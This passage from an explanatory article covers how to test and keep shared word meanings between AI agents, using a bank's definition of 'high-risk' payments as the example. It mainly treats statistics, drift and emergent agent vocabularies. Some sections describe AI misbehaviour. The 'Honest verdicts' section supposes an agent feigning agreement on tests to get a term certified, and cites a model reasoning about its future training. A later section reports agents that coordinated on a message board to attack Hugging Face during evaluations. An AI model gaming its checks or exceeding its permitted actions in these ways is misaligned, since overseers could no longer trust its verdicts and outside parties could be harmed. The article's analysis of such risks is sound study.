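Agents therefore don't all have to interact with each other. Five agents in a ring, each interacting only with its two neighbours, would share one reading even though half of the ten possible pairs never interact, but four agents in a ring might not. An agent that succeeds with a copy of itself is a loop of one, so one such success would be enough for a whole connected network to share one reading. Kondylidis and colleagues suggest that a large population keep a team of three agents to detect misunderstandings,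 and that a newcomer need only succeed with one of them. The derivation supports this and shows that the newcomer could instead succeed with any agent already connected to the team.

The assumptions matter, however. If three agents each send signals that the others never use, no agent receives the signals it sends, so its reading of them is never tested. Small errors also add up. If B and C each misread 1 percent of A's messages, they may differ on up to 2 percent of them, and the possible difference grows with each further comparison along a route. Most importantly, the definition of success has to cover the cases in dispute. Adding a third agent at the bank would change nothing as long as a missed payment counts as a success.

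### What a sound check needs

The two agents at the bank should judge specific payments without seeing each other's verdicts or the expected answer. The payments should include some that are "high-risk" under one plausible reading of the term but not under another. A random sample of 40 of the 1,000 payments would include none of the 20 disputed ones about 44 percent of the time.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, describe one way to find suitable cases. They gave a language model two policies on the same subject and asked for situations that comply with one and violate the other. The bank could do the same with two candidate definitions of "high-risk". The researchers then had raters say whether each policy permits each case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. If *x* is the average verdict, from 0 for "prohibited" to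 1 for "permitted", the disagreement on a case is

4x(1 − x)

This score is 0 if all raters firmly agree and 1 if they split evenly. If the verdicts are "flag" and "do not flag", the bank's two agents would score 1 on each of the 20 disputed payments and 0 on the other 980. Their average would be 0.02 over all the payments, but 1 over a test of only the disputed ones. Scores are therefore comparable only between policies tested on the same cases with the same raters.

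The researchers also wrote policies with a misleading tone, such as ones that sounded decisive but left raters divided. Even though a language model stood in for the raters, the case-based score distinguished the policies that divided them from those that didn't. Models that judged the wording directly failed to do so.

The last requirement is to test the written definition with a new agent. Over several months, the bank's two agents might both have stopped flagging salary payments without writing this down. They would then agree on every salary payment in a test. A third agent that received only their written definition would flag some of those payments, showing the bank that the definition was incomplete.

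The newcomer should preferably run on a different model, because agents built on the same model may fill a gap in the definition in the same way. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested how five models judged compliance with 56 rules. Most tended to read rules broadly, but this tendency varied with the model and the rule. A newcomer with the same tendency as the original agents might also leave out the salary payments, so the unwritten exception would go unnoticed.

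## Certifying terms on shared test cases

Once the bank's two agents have judged the same payments separately, the bank can count how often their verdicts conflict. Schoenegger and colleagues use such counts to decide which words the agents may rely on. A term's *contradiction rate* is the share of cases where the agents' verdicts conflict, counting only cases where both give a definite verdict. A *certified term* is one that has passed a test designed to show, at a stated confidence level, that its contradiction rate is below a set limit.

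### The procedure

An operator first collects cases that both agents can see in the same form, such as payment records, and gives each one a permanent identifier. For each term, the procedure then has five steps:

1. Each agent judges each case and answers yes, no or neutral.
2. A program records every verdict in a ledger, which people can add to but can't secretly alter.
3. The program counts the comparisons *k*, the cases on which both agents answered yes or no, and the contradictions *c*, the comparisons on which their answers differed.
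4. From *c* and *k*, it calculates an upper bound on the true contradiction rate, meaning the rate over all cases of this kind and not only the tested ones.
5. It certifies the term if the bound is no higher than the limit and both agents were definite often enough. For the second condition, it divides *k* by the number of cases on which at least one agent was definite. The result must reach a minimum, which was 0.10 in the simulations.

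When the agents must agree on a decision, they use only certified terms. They can still use other words when exploring a problem or when little is at stake. Schoenegger and colleagues also outline how to retest terms later and recover rejected ones.

Anyone with access to the ledger can repeat the calculation and trace a disagreement to particular payments. An auditor should also ask who chose the test cases, because easy cases produce no contradictions.

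### How many comparisons a term needs

The observed rate, p̂ = c/k, can be too low by luck. If two agents contradict each other on 5 percent of all cases, ten comparisons will still show no contradiction about 60 percent of the time. The procedure allows for this with a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. It finds the highest true rate *p* for which the observed rate is no more than *z* standard deviations too low. At that point

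(p − p̂)² = z² p(1 − p)/k

and the larger solution for *p* is the upper bound *u*:

u = [p̂ + z²/2k + z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k)

For 95 percent confidence, *z* is 1.645. If there are no contradictions, the formula reduces to

u = z²/(k + z²) = 2.706/(k + 2.706)

Without a contradiction, the bound is 0.0504 after 51 comparisons and 0.0495 after 52, so a term needs 52 comparisons to meet a limit of 0.05. One contradiction among the 52 raises the bound to 0.082, and the term then needs 87 comparisons in total, with no further contradictions.

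The usual textbook formula, p̂ + z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/k), would be useless here because it gives a bound of zero whenever there are no contradictions, even after one comparison. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the Wilson formula avoids this and is more accurate in small tests of language models. The textbook formula can also fail in large samples. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated that when the true rate is 0.5 percent, the formula's two-sided 95 percent interval contains it 94.5 percent of the time with 591 observations, but only 79.2 percent of the time with 592.

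Schoenegger and colleagues suggest a limit of 0.02 to 0.05 where safety is at stake and 0.10 to 0.20 for exploratory work. A term with no contradictions needs 133 comparisons to be certified at a limit of 0.02, 25 at 0.10 and 11 at 0.20.

### Results with simulated agents

The first experiment used two simulated agents with six colour words. In each run, the researchers used 400 cases to test the terms and another 600 to measure how often the agents contradicted each other afterwards. The limit was 0.05, and the confidence level was 95 percent. To imitate the inconsistency of real models, they turned 5 percent of verdicts neutral and reversed 1 percent of the rest.

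| How the agents used the words | Contradictions with all terms (%) | Contradictions with certified terms only (%) | Certified terms, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identically | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Differently for some terms | 7.4 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| At random | 40.7 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Contradictions stayed near 2 percent in every condition, which is as low as they could go. If each agent reverses 1 percent of its verdicts, exactly one of the two verdicts being compared will be reversed in 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2 percent, of comparisons. The procedure therefore removed almost all of the disagreement that came from differences in meaning.

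When the agents used the words at random, 95 of the 100 runs ended with no certified terms. That is the right outcome for agents that share no vocabulary, although it leaves them no basis for a joint decision. The 1.8 percent comes from the other five runs. An average of 0.2 certified terms per run means about 20 across all 100, or roughly four in each of those five, so the two random vocabularies in those runs were probably nearly the same by chance.

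The agents in the first row used all six words identically, yet on average they lost more than two of them to noise. A term whose only contradictions come from the reversed verdicts would pass about 35 percent of the time with 52 comparisons and about 63 percent of the time with 156.

Repeating each question is a better use of the same effort. Suppose each agent judges 52 cases three times and the program takes the majority verdict. If the reversals are independent, the majority is wrong in 0.03 percent of cases, and the term passes about 97 percent of the time. The certificate then covers only majority verdicts, so the agents would also have to judge each case three times in their real work.

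### Results with language models

In the second experiment, the researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to moderate online content. Each version learned from 150 examples, labelled in different proportions so that the two would diverge. Their vocabulary was "harmful", "misleading", "sensitive", "spam", "benign" and "escalate". The researchers tested the terms on 120 cases, with a limit of 0.06, and used 50 others to measure the effect.

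Two of the six terms passed: "benign", with no contradictions, and "sensitive", with a contradiction rate of 2 percent. On the 50 new cases, the contradiction rate was 5.3 percent with all six terms and 2.6 percent with only these two.

This is weak evidence. If the agents judged each case once, two terms and 50 cases allow at most 100 comparisons, so 2.6 percent means one or two contradictions. If there were two in 77 comparisons, the Wilson upper bound on the contradiction rate is 7.5 percent, higher than both the limit and the original 5.3 percent. The four rejected terms may not have been much worse than the limit, since they averaged about 6.7 percent if every term had the same number of comparisons.

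The test did not certify "harmful" or "escalate", the terms a moderation system depends on most. The two agents could reliably tell each other that a post was benign, but not that it was harmful or that a person should look at it. The test correctly rejected terms with too many contradictions and showed the operator which definitions needed work. But an operator can't run a moderation service on the two words that passed, and the contradiction rate is lower partly because the agents gave up the harder part of the job.

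### What a pass guarantees

Schoenegger and colleagues state a theorem that if a term is certified at 95 percent confidence, its true contradiction rate is within the limit with a probability of at least 95 percent. They derive this from the Wilson bound, although one phrase in their proof is backwards. It describes the rare event as the bound exceeding the true rate, when it should be the bound falling below it.

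The Wilson bound is also only approximate. If the true rate is 5 percent, the chance of 52 comparisons without a contradiction is 0.95⁵², or 6.9 percent, when it should be at most 5 percent. The exact alternative is the Clopper-Pearson bound, the rate at which *c* or fewer contradictions would occur exactly 5 percent of the time. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly, 2021) compares it with several common methods and finds that only it always delivers the stated confidence. The table compares the two bounds at a limit of 0.05.

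| Contradictions | Comparisons needed (Wilson) | Chance that a term with a true rate of 5% passes (%) | Comparisons needed (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 6.9 | 59 |
| 1 | 87 | 6.4 | 93 |
| 2 | 118 | 6.2 | 124 |
| 3 | 147 | 6.1 | 153 |

This flaw is small and easy to fix, since the exact bound needs only six or seven more comparisons. At low rates, the Wilson upper bound is more often too cautious than too lax. Liu and Kott plotted how often one-sided bounds hold in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion* and found a similar pattern, with sudden dips in some methods near the ends of the range. A dip arises with 52 comparisons, for example, because the lowest bound the formula can give is 4.95 percent. The bound is therefore never too low if the true rate is 4.9 percent, but it is too low after every clean run if the true rate is 5 percent.

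An operator can do more damage by extending a failed test. Suppose it checks 52 cases, finds one contradiction and continues to 87, hoping to find no more. A term with a true contradiction rate of 5 percent then has two chances to pass, and its total probability of passing is about 10 percent. The operator should fix the number of cases beforehand.

A more serious problem is that the theorem's wording confuses two probabilities. The test limits the chance that a bad term passes, but the theorem describes the chance that a passing term is good, which also depends on how many of the terms were bad to begin with. Suppose an operator tests 100 terms with 52 comparisons each, and that good terms have a contradiction rate of 1 percent and bad ones 6 percent. A good term then passes with probability 0.99⁵² ≈ 0.59 and a bad one with probability 0.94⁵² ≈ 0.04.

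If 90 of the 100 terms are good, about 53 good terms and 0.4 bad ones will pass, so fewer than 1 percent of the certified terms will be bad. If only 10 are good, about 6 good terms and 3.6 bad ones will pass, so about 38 percent of the certified terms will be bad. The test passes good and bad terms at the same rates in both cases. Two agents from unrelated companies may be closer to the second case, which is where an operator would most want a guarantee.

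The chance of passing a term that should fail also grows with the number of terms tested. If an operator tests 20 terms that each have a true contradiction rate of 5 percent and a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. To keep this chance below 5 percent, the operator can divide the permitted error for each term by 20. Each term then needs 117 comparisons without a contradiction to pass, instead of 59.

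Disagreements can also add up when a decision depends on several terms. If it uses six certified terms, each with a contradiction rate of 5 percent, the agents could differ on at least one term in up to 30 percent of cases, or about 26 percent if the contradictions are independent. Not every such difference would change the decision. Schoenegger and colleagues' formal statement is consistent with this because it covers only "each individual certified term", but they also write more loosely that the agents' conclusions will agree up to the certified bound. To keep such differences to 5 percent of cases in the worst case, the operator would need a limit of about 0.8 percent for each of the six terms, which takes 358 comparisons per term without a contradiction under the exact test.

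### Easy cases hide the difference

None of these corrections would help with the bank's problem. A random sample of 400 of the 1,000 payments contains about 8 of the 20 on which the agents differ. The observed contradiction rate is 8/400 = 0.02, and the Wilson bound is

u = (0.02 + 0.0034 + 0.0120) / 1.0068 = 0.035

This is below 0.05, so the term passes. A sample of 400 can contain up to 12 contradictions and still pass, so "high-risk" would be certified on about 98 percent of such samples. The calculation is correct, but the 20 disputed payments are a quarter of those the policy agent wants flagged.

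This problem gets worse as the category gets rarer. Suppose the policy agent flagged 3 percent of payments and the execution agent never flagged any. A sample of 400 would contain about 12 contradictions, the bound would be 0.047, and the bank would certify a term that one of its agents never applies.

Neutral verdicts can hide the difference completely. If the execution agent answered "neutral" on the 20 disputed payments, there would be no contradictions. The 10 percent minimum for definite verdicts wouldn't prevent this, because both agents would still be definite on 98 percent of payments. An agent that is neutral about a payment will probably not flag it, so the outcome at the bank would be the same.

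Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they compare two examiners. Many of them use Cohen's kappa, a score that is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows how strongly kappa depends on the mix of cases. Two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was 0.18 when 52 of the 53 were "yes", and 0.77 when the researchers changed the data so that 27 were "yes" and 26 "no". Kappa would not have revealed the bank's problem either, because it is about 0.85 for the bank's two agents, which most readers would take as strong agreement.

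*Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* advises researchers to report all four counts, along with separate figures for positive and negative agreement. At the bank, both agents flag 60 payments, only the policy agent flags 20, only the execution agent flags none, and neither flags 920. The first two counts show that the execution agent does not flag a quarter of the payments that the policy agent flags.

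The bank could also apply the limit to the share of contradictions among payments that at least one agent flags, which is 20/80, or 25 percent. These payments make up 8 percent of the total, so a random sample of 400 would contain about 32 of them, including 8 disputed ones. The bound would be 0.39, so the term would clearly fail. If the agents did agree, the term would need 52 such payments to pass, which would require a random sample of about 650.

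### Looking for disputed cases

Searching for the cases on which the agents differ is more efficient. Comparing two agents requires no human judgement, so the bank can have both agents judge all 1,000 payments. This takes 2,000 verdicts and finds all 20 disputes. The compliance department then has to look only at those 20.

*I Am Going MAD* (2020) used this approach to compare image classifiers. Its method finds the images in a set on which two classifiers differ most, and people label only those. The method assumes that both classifiers are reasonably good, because disagreements between poor ones reveal little.

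Sometimes the agents agree on every available case, and the operator has to create cases on which they disagree. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) notes that several quite different models recognise handwritten digits almost perfectly, so ordinary digits can't show which of them works as people do. The researchers therefore generated images that two models confidently assigned to different classes. At least one of the models must be wrong about such an image. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that the models agree, since the search may have missed the images on which they differ.

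*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* used language models to write requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph that promises the board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs. More than 220,000 of 300,000 such requests drew clearly different responses from at least two of 12 models.

The disputed cases also helped to find faults in the written rules. The researchers checked five OpenAI models against the company's published rules. All five failed the check on 9.7 percent of the requests that divided them most, compared with 0.7 percent of those that divided them least. In the disputed requests, the researchers found rules that contradicted each other or could be read in several ways. The bank could likewise use its 20 payments to find which words in its definition of "high-risk"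 need changing.

The operator must keep disputed cases separate from the random sample. Agents may contradict each other on most of a set chosen for its difficulty, and this doesn't show how often they will do so in ordinary work. Liu and Kott describe how auditors of insurance claims handle a similar problem by sampling some groups more heavily than others. They then weight each group's rate by its share of the total. If the bank tested 60 of the 80 payments that at least one agent flags and 60 of the other 920, it would expect rates of 25 percent and zero, and an overall rate of

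0.08 × 0.25 + 0.92 × 0 = 0.02

The bank should report the 25 percent as well as the 2 percent. It also needs a bound designed for grouped samples, because even the exact method can lose its guarantee when the data are not a simple random sample.

Test cases can expose a dispute without settling it. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared how two models, gemma4 and qwen3.5, applied the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. The models usually chose the same label, but on one post gemma4 chose "intolerance" because the post targeted Christians, while qwen3.5 chose "rude" because of its crude language. When two of the researchers judged which model was right, one accepted both answers and the other preferred gemma4's. As with "high-risk", someone with authority over the policy has to choose a reading.

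### Phrases and contexts

Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure certifies only single terms. Two agents may pass the tests for "high" and "risk" and still differ on "high-risk". The meaning of a phrase does not always follow simply from its parts. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026) notes that a red car is always a car, while an alleged thief may not be a thief. The noun matters too. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) discusses whether a counterfeit scarf is still a scarf. Most people would probably call it a scarf, but would hesitate to call a counterfeit banknote money.

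At 59 comparisons per term, testing 20 adjectives and 50 nouns separately takes 70 × 59 = 4,130 comparisons, while testing all 1,000 adjective-noun phrases takes 59,000. An operator could test only the phrases that decisions depend on and treat each as a single term. The bank would then certify "high-risk payment" without certifying "high" by itself.

A word's meaning can also change with the setting. Schoenegger and colleagues give the example of "sensitive", which may mean one thing in medicine and another in politics. They argue that the term will rightly fail the test if only one agent makes this distinction, but that depends on the mix of test cases. Suppose 380 of 400 cases are political and 20 are medical, and the agents agree on all the political cases but only half of the medical ones. There are 10 contradictions, so the term passes. If a hospital then uses the two agents, they will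 contradict each other half the time.

An agent's instructions are part of the setting too. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), researchers gave the same model different political personas and had it judge harmful content. With Llama-3.1-70B, at least one persona disagreed with the others on 42 percent of the items in one dataset and 96 percent in another. These figures are higher than a comparison of two agents would give, because a single dissenting persona counts as disagreement. Still, they suggest that a certificate should specify the agent's instructions as well as its model.

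### Honest verdicts

The procedure assumes that agents judge test cases as they would judge real ones. An agent could pretend to agree in order to get a term certified, then use the term in its own way. Schoenegger and colleagues consider this unlikely with current systems. The agent would have to recognise the test, foresee what its answers would lead to, keep up the pretence over many cases and switch back later. Such foresight seems less far-fetched since Højmark and Newman (2026) reported, in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, that a model had reasoned, unprompted, about how its outputs might influence its later training.

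Schoenegger and colleagues suggest random test times and secret test cases as safeguards for more capable agents. The bank could go further and use the execution agent's ordinary work, so that the agent has no separate test to recognise. The execution agent already decides whether to flag each payment, so the bank can give the policy agent a sample of the same payments and compare the verdicts. The sample must include payments the execution agent did not flag, because it flagged none of the 20 disputed payments.

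## Keeping meanings matched as agents change and new ones join

A test can only show that two agents used a term the same way on the day of the test. Suppose the bank finds its 20 disputed payments, and the compliance department rules that "high-risk" covers any payment with at least one recorded concern. Both agents adopt the rule and flag the same 80 payments, so the term passes the test. Six months later, the execution agent is flagging only 60 again. A change over time in how an agent uses an agreed term is called *semantic drift*.

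### How an agreed term goes stale

Several ordinary events could have caused this. The vendor may have replaced the agent's model with a newer one that applies "concern" more narrowly. The bank may have fine-tuned the agent on decisions by its analysts, who dismissed most alerts about changes of address. Or a manager may have added "avoid needless alerts" to the system prompt without thinking about the definition.

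The agent may also have lost the definition, for example by storing it only in a memory that later overflowed. *Private Etymology* (2026), a design study of symbols that people and AI systems come to share, notes that a symbol can stay in use after the details of the memory behind it are gone. An agent that forgets what the bank meant by "high-risk" won't pause when it reads the word, because its model already has an everyday meaning for it.

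Two agents that work together can also change what they mean by a term in the same way, as in the earlier example where both stopped flagging salary payments. Comparing their verdicts wouldn't reveal the change, because the verdicts would still match.

A certificate can expire even if neither agent drifts, because the mix of cases can change. Suppose the agents contradict each other on 25 percent of instant payments and 1 percent of all others. If 4 percent of payments are instant, the overall contradiction rate is 0.04 × 25 + 0.96 × 1, or about 2 percent. If instant payments grow to 30 percent, the overall rate rises to about 8 percent.

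### Retesting

Schoenegger and colleagues propose repeating the certification test at regular intervals on a fresh sample of recent cases, and withdrawing the certificate of any term that fails.

The researchers tried this with their simulated agents and six colour words over 50 periods, introducing drift at period 10. Without retesting, contradictions on certified terms rose from 2.2 to 4.6 percent. Retesting removed the drifted term and brought the rate back to about 2 percent, but the average number of certified terms fell from 4.4 to 3.5. When the agents then renegotiated the term's meaning, the average rose to 4.0.

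The 4.6 percent looks harmless because it is below the limit of 5 percent, but it is an average over all the certified terms. If one term in 4.4 drifted and the others stayed at 2.2 percent, the drifted term's own rate was about

4.4 × 4.6 − 3.4 × 2.2 = 12.8 percent

An operator who watched only the average would have had no reason to act.

Frequent retesting can remove good terms, because they sometimes fail by chance. With 59 comparisons and no contradictions allowed, a term with a true contradiction rate of 1 percent has a 55 percent chance of passing one test and a 9 percent chance of passing four in a row. With 153 comparisons and up to three contradictions allowed, these chances rise to 93 and 75 percent. An operator who retests with small samples will gradually lose much of the vocabulary even if no meanings have drifted.

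A failed retest also doesn't show which agent changed. To find out, the operator can have each agent judge some of the old cases again and compare the answers with that agent's earlier verdicts in the ledger. Retests still need fresh cases, because the old ones won't include new kinds of payment.

The timing of retests also matters. Suppose the bank handles 1,000 payments a day, misses 20 a day after a drift, and retests every 30 days. If the drift is equally likely to start on any day, the bank will miss about 300 payments on average before the next test. It can detect drift much sooner by also retesting whenever someone changes a model, a prompt or a memory, if the vendor announces its updates.

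### Why agents misjudge whether they still agree

Agents might instead judge from their everyday exchanges whether they still agree. *Forgetting Our Way to Shared Meaning* (Liu, Tsang and Kelly, 2026) simulates two players that do this, though they are not language models. Each player has a typical example, or *prototype*, for every category, and puts an object into the category with the nearest prototype. Both players see the same object, and each names a category. If they name different categories, each player takes the category the other named and moves its own prototype for that category slightly closer to the object.

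Suppose two agents place payments on a risk scale from 0 to 1, and each labels a payment with the word whose prototype is closest. Agent A's prototypes are 0.2 for "low" and 0.6 for "high", so it calls a payment "high" above 0.4. Agent B's prototypes are 0.2 and 1.0, so its boundary is 0.6. For a payment at 0.5, A announces "high" and B announces "low". If each agent then moves its prototype for the other's word 10 percent of the way toward 0.5, A's "low" goes from 0.2 to 0.23 and B's "high" goes from 1.0 to 0.95. The boundaries are now 0.415 and 0.575, and the gap between them has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.16.

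Players who kept adjusting at the same rate came to agree sooner and ended closer together than players who adjusted less and less. But they took longer to believe that they agreed. A pair counted as believing this once its answers had matched in a set number of consecutive rounds, such as 30 for three categories. Players who keep adjusting keep moving their boundaries, so they occasionally give different answers and break the run, even when they are closer on average.

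This study measures how the players use their categories as well as which words they choose. Its measure is slightly too strict because it compares prototypes. For example, a player with prototypes at 0.1 and 0.7 would sort every payment exactly as agent A originally did, but the measure would still show a distance between them.

### Whose meaning should win

When a term fails a retest, Schoenegger and colleagues let the agent that has given more definite verdicts on the term (the more "entrenched" agent) decide what it means. The other agent adopts that usage, and the term regains its certificate if it passes a new test.

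At the bank, this rule could easily pick the wrong agent. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 payments have incomplete files. The policy agent answers "neutral" on those, while the execution agent gives a definite verdict on every payment. The execution agent has 1,000 definite verdicts to the policy agent's 950, so the policy agent adopts the execution agent's narrower reading. The agents no longer contradict each other in the new test, so the term regains its certificate, but neither agent flags the 20 payments. The bank is worse off because a retest could previously have revealed the dispute.

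The rule counts how often an agent gives a definite verdict, so an agent that admits it doesn't know loses influence. The rule is meant to respect precedent, but an agent with a long record of definite verdicts can have used the term wrongly throughout. If agents benefit from having their own reading chosen, the rule also gives them a reason never to answer "neutral".

The rule has some merit when the choice is arbitrary. Two agents that disagree about where blue becomes green may only need a quick decision, and either boundary will do. The simulation used colour words and measured success by agreement, so it could not have shown any harm from choosing the wrong agent. Schoenegger and colleagues call the rule a simple heuristic and expect that some applications will need a better one.

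The compliance department decides what "high-risk" means. If nobody there is available, the agents could return to the verdicts that both gave in the original test, which the ledger still holds. This would undo accidental drift but also any deliberate change, so the operator has to record policy changes in the ledger too.

### How differences add up in a group

The certification test compares two agents, but a term often passes through several. Let d(A, B) be the share of cases on which A and B give opposite verdicts, and assume that every agent gives a definite verdict on every case. If A and C give opposite verdicts on a case, B must contradict one of them. Therefore

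d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C)

If A and B differ on at most 5 percent of a set of cases, and B and C differ on at most 5 percent of the same set, A and C can differ on up to 10 percent. Out of 1,000 payments, A and B might differ on 50 and B and C on another 50, so A and C would differ on 100. If B differed from A and C on the same 50 payments, A and C would agree on all 1,000, because both would give the opposite of B's verdict on those 50.

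In a line of 20 agents, there are 19 links, so the first and last agents could differ on as many as 95 percent of cases. If the disputes at each link are independent of those at the others, the expected figure is

(1 − 0.9¹⁹)/2 = 43 percent

which is not much better than tossing a coin.

The rule fails when verdicts can be neutral. If B is neutral on 400 of the 1,000 payments, A and C could contradict each other on all 400 without either contradicting B. An agent that connects others in this way therefore needs to give a definite verdict on nearly every case that matters.

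An operator can avoid relying on chains by testing every pair of agents, which for 20 agents takes 20 × 19/2 = 190 tests. Alternatively, it can test each agent against one fixed record of cases and their correct verdicts. That takes only 20 tests, but two agents that each differ from the record on at most 5 percent of cases can differ from each other on up to 10 percent.

Checking agents against a record instead of against each other saves less work than it appears to, because all the agents can judge the same cases. To show with 95 percent confidence that every pair disagrees on at most 5 percent of cases, each pair needs 161 comparisons without a contradiction. If all 20 agents judge the same 161 cases, they give 3,220 verdicts, and a program can make all the comparisons. To get the same guarantee from a record, each agent must disagree with it on at most 2.5 percent of cases. Showing this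 takes 237 cases per agent, or 4,740 verdicts, and someone also has to prepare the record.

The record is useful when the group changes. A new agent, or an old one with a new model, can take the test alone while the other 19 carry on working. If the agents belong to several companies, none of them has to answer questions from the others. The compliance department can supply the verdicts, which makes its meaning the standard. If all the agents drift in the same way, their answers will differ from the record.

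Without a record, a newcomer could take the test with one member of the group. When nobody makes errors, a newcomer who matches one member of a well-connected group matches them all. But if the newcomer differs from that member on up to 5 percent of cases, and that member differs from the others on up to 5 percent, the newcomer may differ from the others on as many as 10 percent.

A record also needs new cases when the bank starts to handle a new kind of payment, and new verdicts when the policy changes. The operator should keep some cases secret, since an agent that has trained on the answers can pass without applying the definition.

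### Words that agents coin themselves

A record can't cover terms the operator doesn't know about, and groups of language-model agents can develop shared expressions without anyone's help. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 agents play a version of the naming game. In each interaction, two agents chose one letter each from a set of ten. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five interactions and did not know that it belonged to a group.

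With three of the four models, the whole group was using one letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached a consensus. The researchers then started with groups that had already settled on one of two letters, and added agents that always chose the other. Changing everyone's choice took 2 percent of the group (about one agent in 48) for one combination of model and letter, and 67 percent for another. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter without any such agents.

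These results show that a convention can spread, and sometimes change, without an operator deciding that it should. But the letters don't refer to anything, so the results show only that agents can come to use the same letter, not that they can agree on which cases it covers.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) argues that most tests resemble exams that last minutes or hours, while real agents may run for weeks or months. Emergence, a company in New York, studies agents over longer periods. In its second experiment, described in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026), researchers watched eight simulated worlds of ten agents each for 16 days. Seven worlds used a single model each, and the eighth used a mixture. The agents had more than 120 tools and access to real news. They coined expressions without being told to, and the researchers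 could work out what some of these meant.

| World | Expression | Meaning, according to the researchers | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | clean null | a verified absence of a signal, which itself counts as evidence | 863 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | name-first | taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it | 1,065 |
| Mixed | cold read | an independent check that settles a dispute | 1,472 |

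The researchers also measured the share of messages they could not understand. It approached 55 percent in the Gemini world and 50 percent in the GPT world, and passed 40 percent in the Claude world. It reached 20 percent in the DeepSeek world and stayed below 5 percent in the Qwen and Mistral worlds for almost the whole experiment. The Grok world collapsed on the fourth day.

Neither measure shows that the agents understood one another. The counts show that an expression spread, and a message that puzzles a researcher may also puzzle the receiving agent. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, notes that some of the messages used technical jargon with no clear referent. He also rejects the more dramatic headlines because the experiment did not show that the agents had invented a whole new language or hidden anything on purpose. Emergence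 ran each world only once, so another run might produce different expressions or fewer of them.

Words that agents act on are better evidence of shared use. Baronchelli also discusses an investigation by METR and Redwood Research into agents that found a common message board during OpenAI's evaluations. Some of the agents used it to organise an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. On that board, words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" came to affect what agents did. If agents stop when they read "STOP", they agree on at least the clear cases, though they might still differ on whether it also applies to work already begun.

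Researchers can study this more carefully in games where agents must understand each other to succeed. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a platform for such games. In one game, a stranger finds a sick alien, calls a doctor and describes the symptoms, and the doctor has to give instructions based on that description. The alien gets worse while they talk, so the agents have a reason to develop shorthand. Because the doctor has to act on that shorthand, success is better evidence of shared use than two matching letters, although a pair can still succeed with different interpretations. The researchers also built the platform to study how such languages spread to new agents.

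An operator can already test a coined expression like any other term, and can test the group's written definition by having a newcomer apply it. For "clean null", the test cases could be reports of missing signals, including some from sensors that were switched off or that nobody had checked. If the agents' verdicts matched, the operator could add the expression to the record. Otherwise, the agents should spell out what they mean whenever a decision depends on the expression.

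## What can be guaranteed in principle

If an operator tests "clean null" on 200 reports and the agents agree on all of them, they might still disagree on the next one. More testing makes this less likely but cannot rule it out. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied how much certainty agents could reach even with ideal methods, including what can be inferred about meaning from verdicts, what agents can confirm by exchanging messages, what they can achieve without a common language, and when a translation between two sets of concepts must exist.

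### Many meanings fit the same verdicts

The certification test rests on Quine's idea that verdicts reveal meaning, but he also used that idea to argue that no translation is uniquely correct. In *Word and Object*, he imagines a translator among people whose language she doesn't know. A rabbit runs past and a man says "Gavagai". The translator then asks him "Gavagai?" in other situations and records whether he agrees or disagrees. He agrees whenever there is a rabbit, so she translates the word as "rabbit". But whenever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, so his answers fit "undetached rabbit part" equally well.

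The translator could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but a "yes" would not settle whether the word means the whole animal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives Quine's reason. To ask the question, she must already have translated the man's phrase for "is the same as", and that phrase might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". He would then say "yes" whether gavagai meant the whole rabbit or a part of one.

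The weaker of this argument's two claims is that a finite set of verdicts fits many extensions. If an agent has judged 200 of the bank's 1,000 payments, there are 2⁸⁰⁰ ways it could sort the other 800 into "high-risk" and "not high-risk". Two meanings can also differ only after a certain date. One agent might apply "high-risk" to any payment with at least one recorded concern, while another does the same until 1 January and then requires two concerns. Verdicts from before 1 January would not distinguish them.

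Quine's stronger claim is that rival translations would remain even if we knew everything the man would say in every possible situation, and that no further fact makes one of them correct. His argument depends on two premises, that only facts about observable behaviour are relevant to meaning and that several incompatible translations can fit all of that behaviour.

Noam Chomsky objected that scientific theories also go beyond the evidence, yet nobody concludes that there is no fact about whether trees exist. Quine replied that translation has an additional problem, because we can still choose between rival translations even after we have settled on one theory of nature, with all its physical facts. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to improve the question about the ear and the foot so that only one translation would survive. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard argued that a determined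 translator can always save the others by reinterpreting more of the language. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* takes the middle position that indeterminacy is a matter of degree and probably not very high.

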